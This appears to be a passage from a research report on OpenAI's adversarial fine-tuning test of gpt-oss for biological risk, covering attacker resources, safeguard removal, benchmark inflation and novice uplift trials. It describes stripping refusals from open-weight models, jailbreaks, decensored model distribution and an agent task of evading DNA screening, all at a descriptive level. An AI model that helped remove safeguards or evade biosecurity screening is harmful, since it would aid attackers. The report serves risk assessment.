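Few past attackers spent $1 million or more. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, just under what OpenAI assumed. But Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, so a non-state group can have far more money than OpenAI assumed. Some attackers could also have raised more than they spent.

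Zhang puts the price of an Nvidia H100 chip at roughly $40,000, so $1 million would buy 25. Repeating the original training of gpt-oss-120b on 25 chips would take more than nine years. Someone who downloads the finished weights doesn't need to repeat it and can spend the whole budget on further training.

Attackers could take longer than any evaluator, but most have not planned for years. In the American terrorism cases that Zhang uses, the middle half of planning periods lasted from about three weeks to three months.

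The attributes also vary separately, so a person can be far behind OpenAI in one and far ahead of a novice in another. Zhang gives the example of a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and can use a shared university laboratory. This person could not pay for OpenAI's training run, but they also would not need the model to teach them much biology. Zhang suggests that the model might help them more as a collaborator or a planning aid. A test of recall of biological facts would measure little of that kind of help.

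### The High threshold is about novices

The main reason to think the test exaggerates the danger is that novices, whom OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns, have the most to gain from a tuned model but are the least likely to be able to make one. Those who could do the training are mostly well-funded experts, who tend to need the help less. As Zhang notes, someone with deep expertise needs only marginal assistance from an AI system.

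According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. So even attackers with their own scientists may benefit from a model, although OpenAI's High threshold does not measure that benefit.

METR had asked about attackers with few resources, but OpenAI's published threat model describes only a well-funded expert. It gives no budget or skill level for a poorer attacker, so readers cannot tell how much less OpenAI expects such an attacker to achieve.

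Other companies have described attackers who fall between the two. Zhang quotes the policy of the AI company Magic, which describes a hypothetical attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although they cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them.

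OpenAI simulates an expert attacker because, according to its Preparedness Framework as quoted by Zhang, it aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation" by people trying to misuse a model. A company with a closed model can assume that most of these people will never get the weights. Google DeepMind makes this point about chemical and biological weapons in its policy. It considers the actors who would gain most to be low- and medium-resourced, and thinks they are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing a model. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on this assumption, because anyone can download the weights.

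### How much of the result needed OpenAI's resources

An attacker would also have to find training data, which is not among Zhang's attributes. Some of what OpenAI used was available to anyone. Wallace and colleagues took questions from four published benchmarks and got the laboratory procedures for their error-finding set from the internet. o3, a commercial model, inserted the errors. OpenAI could have blocked a customer who used it to prepare an attack, but this is less of an obstacle now that open-weight models are stronger. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories for its open-weight model Kimi K3.

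OpenAI's internal question sets and the Deep Research browsing tasks would be much harder to get. A small group would have to hire specialists or write its own substitutes. A state programme could probably do this, but a novice could not.

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the biology gain came from anti-refusal training and browsing, and that the specialised biology data added little. In cybersecurity, they also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from an unreleased precursor of o3. No outsider could have had these solutions, but training on them brought no improvement.

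It is harder to say what an outsider would need to reproduce the browsing gain. OpenAI had already taught the released gpt-oss to use a browsing tool, so anyone who downloads the model can connect it to the web. The evaluators then trained it further on the Deep Research tasks. If web access alone produced most of the eight-point gain on the Tacit Knowledge benchmark, someone with modest technical skill could get the same gain, but if most of it came from the extra training, an attacker would need something like OpenAI's data.

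OpenAI's scores for a version given only anti-refusal training offer a rough idea of what an attacker with far fewer resources could achieve. That version came within about ten points of the fully trained model on Gryphon Free Response. On ProtocolQA, all the training together added less than two points, so an attacker who could only remove refusals would have missed very little.

This is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI's resources inflated the biology result for gpt-oss. The evaluators' expertise and money improved the result only slightly, so an attacker without them would do nearly as well. The evidence is narrow, though, because a team that spent years on a larger dataset might gain much more from it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before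 release, so there is no second case to compare.

Zhang recommends that evaluators decide and record before the test which methods suit each level of technical skill, such as prompts alone for a basic attacker and fine-tuning for an expert. A developer could then report a worst case for each kind of attacker instead of a single one for all of them.

### The cost of removing refusals

Anti-refusal training matters most for a poorly equipped attacker because it is the easiest part of the evaluators' method to repeat. Researchers at RAND reached this conclusion in a 2026 study of several open-weight models, which they found "quite comparable" in capability to frontier models. In an interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biology, said that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of "many capable actors". That group is broader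 than OpenAI's assumed attacker but does not obviously include novices. Guerra gave no prices and did not name the models, so her account doesn't show how low the cost was.

*Open Technical Problems* estimates roughly that, for tampering in general, even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI assumed its attacker had a budget at least ten thousand times larger.

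Recent reporting suggests that the skill needed has also fallen. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes how Financial Times journalists used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told them that this might once have taken a more informed and persistent person but is now much easier for the average person. Zhang's taxonomy puts every direct change to a model's weights, including the removal of refusals, in the Expert tier. That tier fits the training OpenAI did but overstates the skill needed to run a ready-made tool.

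The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. Guerra thinks that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow down a sophisticated state weapons programme. RAND (2026), announcing her team's strategy for preventing biological attacks, similarly says that cutting off information and materials may disrupt a lone individual, but that a well-funded group or state is harder to disrupt. Safeguards on an open-weight model offer only weak protection against a lone individual if somebody else has already removed them and posted the modified model.

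### One group can publish for everyone

The same could happen with a model that someone has trained to be more dangerous. If one capable group publishes the weights, other attackers only have to download them. The typical attacker's skill would then matter very little, and a developer would have to consider whether anyone with the necessary resources is likely to publish such a model.

A small chance for each group can add up to a large chance overall. Suppose 200 groups could do the training and each has a 1% chance of ever publishing the result. If they act independently, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one does is about 87%.

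Both starting numbers are made up for illustration, and changing them changes the answer a great deal:

| Groups able to do it | Chance that each publishes | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% |

The calculation also assumes that groups decide independently, but they may face the same laws, follow the same professional norms and use the same websites to host their models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared rule stops all 200 from publishing, and that otherwise each independently has a 2% chance of publishing. The average chance for each group is still 1%, but the chance that at least one publishes falls from 87% to about 49%.

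The 1% also depends on a group deciding to do the training, paying for it, succeeding and then publishing the model. Terrorists who had spent a million dollars on a model would have little reason to share it, since publication could attract attention to them. A company or university is more likely to publish its models but less likely to train them for harm. The biology start-up in METR's example is worrying because it has legitimate reasons both to train a model and to publish it. OpenAI kept the weights of its maliciously fine-tuned model private and described the procedure only in general terms.

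However, the chance that some attacker could match the evaluators grows over time, since a group that cannot do the training this year may be able to later.

A developer therefore can't dismiss the ceiling just because most attackers could not reach it themselves, although the argument about redistribution does not show that publication is likely. To dismiss the ceiling, the developer would also need some reason to think that few groups could reach it, that those groups are very unlikely to publish, or that something would stop all of them at once.

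### What published variants add so far

People who have published altered models so far seem mainly to have removed the models' refusals. The creator of the tool that the Financial Times tested told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and download counts don't show how many people use the models or what for. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Companies have also published altered models. Wallace and colleagues cite an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek R1 from the search company Perplexity.

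In tests by the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice, modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons and malware. This shows that they comply, but not that they have learned anything new. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026), a report by Crimson Flare finds that uncensored models could make sensitive knowledge easier to reach, but does not establish that an inexperienced person could build a working weapon with AI alone.

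None of these accounts describes a published model that someone had trained to be better at making weapons, but that is only weak evidence that no such model exists. According to CBS News, Anthropic was able to discover that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly because it runs a closed system and can see how customers use it. Nobody can monitor a model on private hardware this way. A published variant is easier to find, but someone would still have to test it to learn what it can do, and a model trained for ordinary virology research would not look suspicious among thousands of others.

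Removing refusals accounted for much of the biology gain in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, so it may not matter much that published variants do only that. A novice who downloads an uncensored copy could have most of the measured capability without fine-tuning the model themselves. The variants' lack of further training would matter more for a model that improved greatly with specialist data.

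## Whether higher benchmark scores after fine-tuning mean greater capability

Specialist training makes a model more dangerous only if it makes the model better at biology, and a higher score on a biology test does not prove that the model has improved. Scores can also rise after fine-tuning because the training material resembled the test, because the model stopped refusing to answer, or because the test was faulty. The gpt-oss evaluators had to deal with all three, and removing refusals had by far the largest effect.

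### Training on material that resembles the test

Some of the resemblance between OpenAI's training material and its tests was deliberate. In its model card, OpenAI describes part of the training as "maximizing capabilities relevant to Preparedness benchmarks", and the error-finding set that it added at METR's request was meant to resemble ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues report that the training material also included BioLP-bench, a public benchmark on understanding laboratory protocols, and cloning problems from LAB-Bench, the collection that ProtocolQA comes from. Gryphon Scientific, which helped make the training set on tacit knowledge, also helped write two of the four main tests.

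Researchers treat training on the test questions themselves as cheating. Practising on similar questions is a different matter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they found that it can badly distort comparisons between models. They tested 56 language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They then fitted each model's accuracy, A, to this formula:

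A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, r is the score from guessing, and α is how quickly accuracy grows with computing power. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computing power. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

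The researchers then gave all 56 models the same practice, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Giving the practice only to older models raised their scores by about 9 and 22 points on the two tests, roughly the size of the original gap. Most of the newer models' apparent advantage therefore seems to have come from more practice at the kind of task tested.

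The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and probably hadn't memorised the answers. On two other benchmarks, they had no clear advantage over older models when the evaluators checked which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They had a large advantage when the same questions listed the options in MMLU's style.

Similarly, in biology, a model trained to find errors in written procedures might do better on ProtocolQA without being any more useful to someone whose experiment has failed. But the same research gives a reason to expect a small effect for gpt-oss. The newer models gained much less from extra training of this kind than the older ones, apparently because they had already had plenty of it, and OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively on reasoning and question answering before the test began.

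Later work by the same group supports fine-tuning models before testing them. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without identical fine-tuning for each benchmark. Without fine-tuning, two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better around 76% of the time. With it, they agreed around 88% of the time. (These percentages are converted from Kendall's tau, which rose from 0.52 to 0.76.) A tuned score may therefore be a better guide to how a model compares with others on different tasks. However, the result only concerns rankings, and a model can rank first on every test and still be little help in a laboratory. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters. The method also requires the same tuning for every model, whereas OpenAI tuned only its own.

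Narrow training can also teach a skill that carries over to other kinds of tasks. In *DSGym* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model on general data-analysis tasks, and the model also improved on scientific tasks of a kind not in the training set. When they removed shortcut solutions from the test, the fine-tuned models lost much less of their score than other small open models did.

### Separating compliance from skill

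An evaluator can separate compliance from skill by testing three versions of a model: the released version, one with only anti-refusal training, and one that also has browsing and specialist training. The score difference between the first two measures compliance, and the difference between the last two measures what the browsing and specialist training added. OpenAI's charts include the anti-refusal version, so they meet METR's request for figures on refusals.

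The table gives the scores for gpt-oss in percent. As before, they are approximate values that Papernotes gives for OpenAI's charts.

| Benchmark | Released | Anti-refusal training only | Fully tuned | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | about 62 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | about 68 | 75.7 | 7.7 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | no refusals to remove | 28.2 | 1.7 |
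| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | few refusals to remove | 25.7 | 2.7 |

Compliance accounts for about 87% of the gain on Gryphon Free Response. It accounts for almost none of the gain on the other three tests, because their questions look harmless and the released model already answered them. The comparison depends on the assumption that anti-refusal training does not teach biology, which seems safe for gpt-oss because its scores on general science questions and on Tacit Knowledge barely changed.

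The released model's score of zero is also not comparable with other companies' models' scores on the same test. Those models refused some of the questions too, but OpenAI got around the refusals by using jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) and sampling repeated answers. Only the released gpt-oss still had its refusals counted as failures.

Only about a seventh of the rise from 0 to 71.5 reflects new biological skill, and the rest comes from the end of refusals. The whole rise still matters for assessing risk, because an attacker cannot use a model's knowledge if the model refuses to answer. Anti-refusal training adds no biological knowledge, but it lets users get more of the existing knowledge out of the model.

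### Faults in the tests

A faulty test can give every model too high a score, as the earlier version of ProtocolQA did. METR does not say what was wrong with it, but one likely problem is that models could look up the answers. The questions are altered versions of published procedures, so a model with a web browser could find the original and compare the two. OpenAI says it reran o3 with a list of blocked websites, including a popular online collection of protocols. It also used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged case.

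Since OpenAI's decision to classify a model as High may depend on ProtocolQA, an inflated score there might have led the company to hold back a model unnecessarily. Blocking websites corrects for this, but a real attacker can visit those sites, so the corrected test may understate how much the model could help with a published procedure.

Gryphon Free Response may have a different weakness, in how its answers are graded. OpenAI had another of its models, o1-preview, grade the long answers against a marking scheme, and adjusted both the grader and the scheme after checking them with a biosecurity expert. OpenAI has not published the scheme, but if it awards points for each relevant detail, it could favour long and thorough answers, which language models produce easily and busy experts may not. This could partly explain how models that OpenAI considered below High scored more than three times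 the expert baseline. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators avoid human or model graders where they can and use a program to check the finished work instead.

### Why inflation was probably small for gpt-oss

Training for the test could not have inflated the biology scores much, because the relevant scores hardly rose. On ProtocolQA, the benchmark OpenAI had specifically trained for, the gain was equivalent to about two more correct answers out of 108. Even if familiarity with the test explains the whole gain, that is less than two percentage points. The tuned model still scored only about half as high as the experts.

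TroubleshootingBench is harder to prepare for because its procedures are not available online. Experts who adapted a published procedure had to change at least several steps. Many of the errors are in physical technique, such as how someone breaks up a tissue sample. The tuned model gained slightly more on this test than on ProtocolQA. If resemblance to the training data had produced the gains, the gain on ProtocolQA should have been larger. Both gains are only one or two questions, so the difference means little, but neither gain suggests that the scores are much inflated.

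Taking the most common of many answers to each question didn't help either. That method works when a model usually gets a question right but sometimes gets it wrong, so the lack of improvement suggests that the model's mistakes came mostly from consistent gaps in its knowledge.

Further training might still have taught the model the skill, despite the small gain on ProtocolQA. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn from experience, warns that improvement may only reflect reuse of a template if the training tasks directly demonstrate the test procedure. It also warns that a lack of improvement does not show that an agent is unable to learn when the training tasks are unrelated to the test. OpenAI's synthetic data trained the model only to spot an inserted error, whereas ProtocolQA tests whether it can fix a procedure after a failed result. Data that matched this task better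 might have raised the score more, and the gain might then have reflected a real improvement in the skill.

So the scores offer little support for the claim that fine-tuning made gpt-oss look much more skilled than it was. Apart from any gains, the scores themselves may overstate practical ability, because a model can answer 76% of the questions about tacit knowledge correctly and still be unable to complete a piece of laboratory work. Newer tests come closer to measuring this ability by having the model do the work.

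### Tests in which AI agents do the work

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task in several steps. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, gave agents three tasks in molecular biology. The first was to design short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence. The second was to disguise such pieces so that DNA suppliers' screening systems would not recognise them. The third was to write a program for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA.

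Liu and colleagues tested eight models and compared them with biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Task | Human experts, mean | Models, lowest to highest | Kimi K2.5 (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Evading DNA screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.44 |
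| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.73 |

The models did best on the two tasks with well-documented methods. They were weaker at evading screening, for which there is no published procedure. Three of the eight models refused that task every time, and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues excluded refused attempts from the scores, which avoids mistaking refusal for inability but can leave very few attempts to average. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scored perfectly on designing fragments but refused more than half of the attempts.

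The comparison with experts probably overstates the models' relative ability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software, whereas in the test they had to write code. Some of the experts' errors were programming errors. Only 9 to 13 experts contributed to each baseline, and each had at most five hours per task.

The study's most useful evidence for judging benchmark scores comes from a laboratory test. Liu and colleagues asked o4-mini-high, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, to program a real robot to assemble DNA from a standard commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot and the positions of the materials. If the program failed to start, the assistant passed on the error message but made no corrections. All three attempts produced DNA with the expected sequence.

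The model did better on the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because it did not always check its own work in simulation, while in the laboratory the assistant kept returning error messages until the program ran. A benchmark can therefore understate what a model can do with a little human help. But this was a routine procedure with harmless DNA, and a person did the remaining laboratory work. The model had also not been maliciously fine-tuned, so the experiment does not show whether higher scores from such training would carry over to laboratory work in the same way.

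SecureBio had earlier given the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss agent tasks in fragment design and screening, but OpenAI published no scores for them.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), found a wider gap between knowledge and performance. It tested seven models on their ability to use specialised biology software, such as programs that design proteins. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which program performs a certain function, but all seven did worse when they had to choose a program for a particular biological project. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The project questions were a separate set, not the same questions with context added, so they may also have been harder in other ways.

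Lee and colleagues then had agents operate two of the programs. The agents could often run them, but most were inconsistent, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes in working without supervision. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help. OpenAI found a similar problem in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss failed mostly because of poor general working habits. A biology test of written questions would not detect that problem.

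RAND graded whether an agent followed a sensible procedure. It did no laboratory work and did not check whether the proteins the agents designed would function, so even a perfect score would not show that the design was good.

### Checks that would tell skill from familiarity

These studies suggest several ways to find out whether a fine-tuned model has learned a skill or has only become familiar with a test:

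- **Change the form of the question.** A model that has learned to troubleshoot should improve on multiple-choice questions, on short answers and in a conversation with someone describing a failed experiment. If the gain appears in only one format, the model has probably learned the format.
- **Train a second copy on harmless material in the same format.** Evaluators could use faulty recipes or repair manuals. If that copy gains as much on ProtocolQA as the one trained on biology, the biology data taught it little biology.
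- **Decide in advance what should carry over.** The builders of *GDPevo* spread a set of rules across five training tasks and recombined them in five new ones. They specified beforehand which parts of each test the training had prepared the agent for.
- **Look for overlap in meaning as well as wording.** For *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. An exact match is not enough, because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, paraphrased test questions can slip through.
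- **Keep one test untouched until the end.** Evaluators who keep checking the same test while they adjust the training can fit the model to it without copying a single question. Wallace and colleagues describe a separate set of problems for monitoring the cyber training but not for the biology training.

TroubleshootingBench partly meets the last two conditions, since its procedures were unpublished and OpenAI added it in response to its reviewers.

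The most direct check is to give the model the same harmless laboratory problem before and after fine-tuning and compare how often experiments succeed when they follow its advice. This would be expensive because it requires many experiments. Three successes out of three, as in the robot experiment, are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. Evaluators would need nearly 400 experiments with each version of the model to reliably detect an improvement from 50% to 60%.

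## What trials with human novices show

The largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work found at most a modest benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with AI models and the rest with only the internet. They did not compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but one of the models they provided was o3, which did about as well on biology tests as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned as a worst case. Their results therefore give some idea of what a novice could have done with that version.

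### The laboratory trial

The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. This makes them a reasonable match for the novice described in OpenAI's High threshold. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet group and 77 to the group with models.

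Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included some they did not need. The only laboratory training they received was in safety.

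The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked its access to AI tools. The other group could use the same sources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to catch dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before they were randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

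Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose as their main measure the number of people who completed cell culture, cloning and virus production, which they call the core sequence. Only nine people completed all three. The table shows how many people succeeded at each task. Most of the counts for individual tasks are calculated from the differences and ratios they published.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
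|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 |
| Core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, but if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the higher chance that one result would be significant by luck. The group with models also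 succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

People with AI models tended to get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the group with AI models. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems. Under a statistical model that accounts for this ordering, the probability that AI models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

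### What the trial can rule out

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants or too few of them succeed. Its power is the probability of finding a statistically significant result if an effect of a certain size exists. To reach 90% power, Hong and colleagues needed about 75 people per group, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately expected lower rates, 12% and 27%, but even these were far too high.

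With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a true odds ratio of 2. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the planners' own method of calculation, a 90% chance of detecting such a rise would require about 440 people per group.

The trial still rules out the large gain in percentage points that the planners and forecasters expected. The success rate for the core sequence was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The planners had assumed a gain of about 22 points and the forecasters 15, both well outside that range. However, the trial does not rule out a doubling of a very low success rate. The interval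 for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of slightly more than 2 that both groups had expected. A doubling could matter if many people tried, because twice as many would succeed.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the core sequence also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that range, and about an 85% probability that AI models help at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance.

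A ratio of 1.42 would be a modest uplift, and even the top of the range is well below the level that forecasters found alarming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody has measured this connection, but their judgement suggests how large an uplift would have to be to change their view of the risk.

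### Where the novices got stuck

Only 12 people with models and 14 without them succeeded at cloning, which limited how many could complete the core sequence. Any help the models gave with cells or viruses could therefore make little difference to the main result.

Cloning was difficult partly because participants had to analyse DNA sequences and decide which fragments and chemicals they needed, tasks the models often got wrong. People with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but took about as long to request the right ones. The models were better at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells.

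More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells with neither a mentor nor an AI model, which counts against a simple version of the argument about tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard. At least for a routine technique in a well-equipped laboratory, hands-on skill seems to have been less of an obstacle than Ouagrham-Gormley's account suggests. The novices may have learned some of that skill from videos, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But skills learned from YouTube don't add to a model's uplift, because the internet group could use YouTube too.

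If wrong answers from the models caused many of the failures in cloning, better models could remove that obstacle. The AI agents that Liu and colleagues tested did well at designing DNA fragments, a related task, so a repeat of the trial with newer models might show a larger effect.

The participants with models may also have used them badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. But those who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, this group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

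### Novices working on a computer

Trials of written and computer-based work show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, which OpenAI had also used on gpt-oss. Ten people without a scientific background worked through the six written sets over two months. They alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and Python skills did the two coding sets, and most completed a single task either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were mostly from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial and included o3.

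Novices with models did better than novices with the internet alone on seven of the eight sets. On the virology test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group and 22.2% for expert virologists. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for the internet-only group and 31.0% for experts. The largest gain was in designing DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78 out of 1.

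In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. That is roughly three and a half times as high, far more than the ratio of 1.42 in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats this figure, but it is an odds ratio.

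Only one set showed no gain, a long virology problem on which novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on, and they suggest that this removed the main advantage of having a model, finding the right source. If so, a model adds little for someone who already has the key document. The evidence is weak, though, because participants accidentally received incomplete instructions for this problem.

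The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, so some participants probably overruled correct answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from this test posted online, so the result may be weak evidence that human judgement helped.

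OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning tests scored the model alone. A novice using the same model may perform much worse than the model does by itself, even when the task is only to answer questions. This gap may not last, because people can learn when to trust a model.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written sets. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have used the models better than an ordinary novice would. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, which could make the novices look better by comparison. But novices with AI had a large advantage over those with only the internet, and it appeared in both written and coding tasks.

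Earlier studies of written planning found much less uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant, and that a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. These studies used older models and different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with the later ones, but the difference is consistent with uplift on written tasks having grown as models improved.

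### Why written tasks and laboratory work give different answers

On a written task, a novice can hand in what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models gave longer answers and more often used step-by-step lists, and concluded that the answers often contained the models' own text. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the model's advice, and may not notice a mistake until days later, when the cells have died. A model can help find the mistake, but only if the novice describes what happened accurately.

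Novices also ask different questions from experts. Specialists write the questions in most biology benchmarks, using the right terms and including the relevant details. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. This would help to explain why o3 gave novices only a modest advantage in the laboratory, even though it outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors.

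Laboratory procedures also have many steps that must all succeed. If a procedure has ten steps and a novice has a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing all ten is about 35%. Better advice on one step helps little if another step usually fails, as cloning did in the trial. A test made up of separate questions doesn't reflect this, because it gives credit for each correct answer regardless of the others.

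The type of work may not explain all of the difference between the two studies, which also recruited different people and measured success differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed how much the models helped with cell culture, but they checked only that task and nobody in their trial had much experience.

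### The Beam trial

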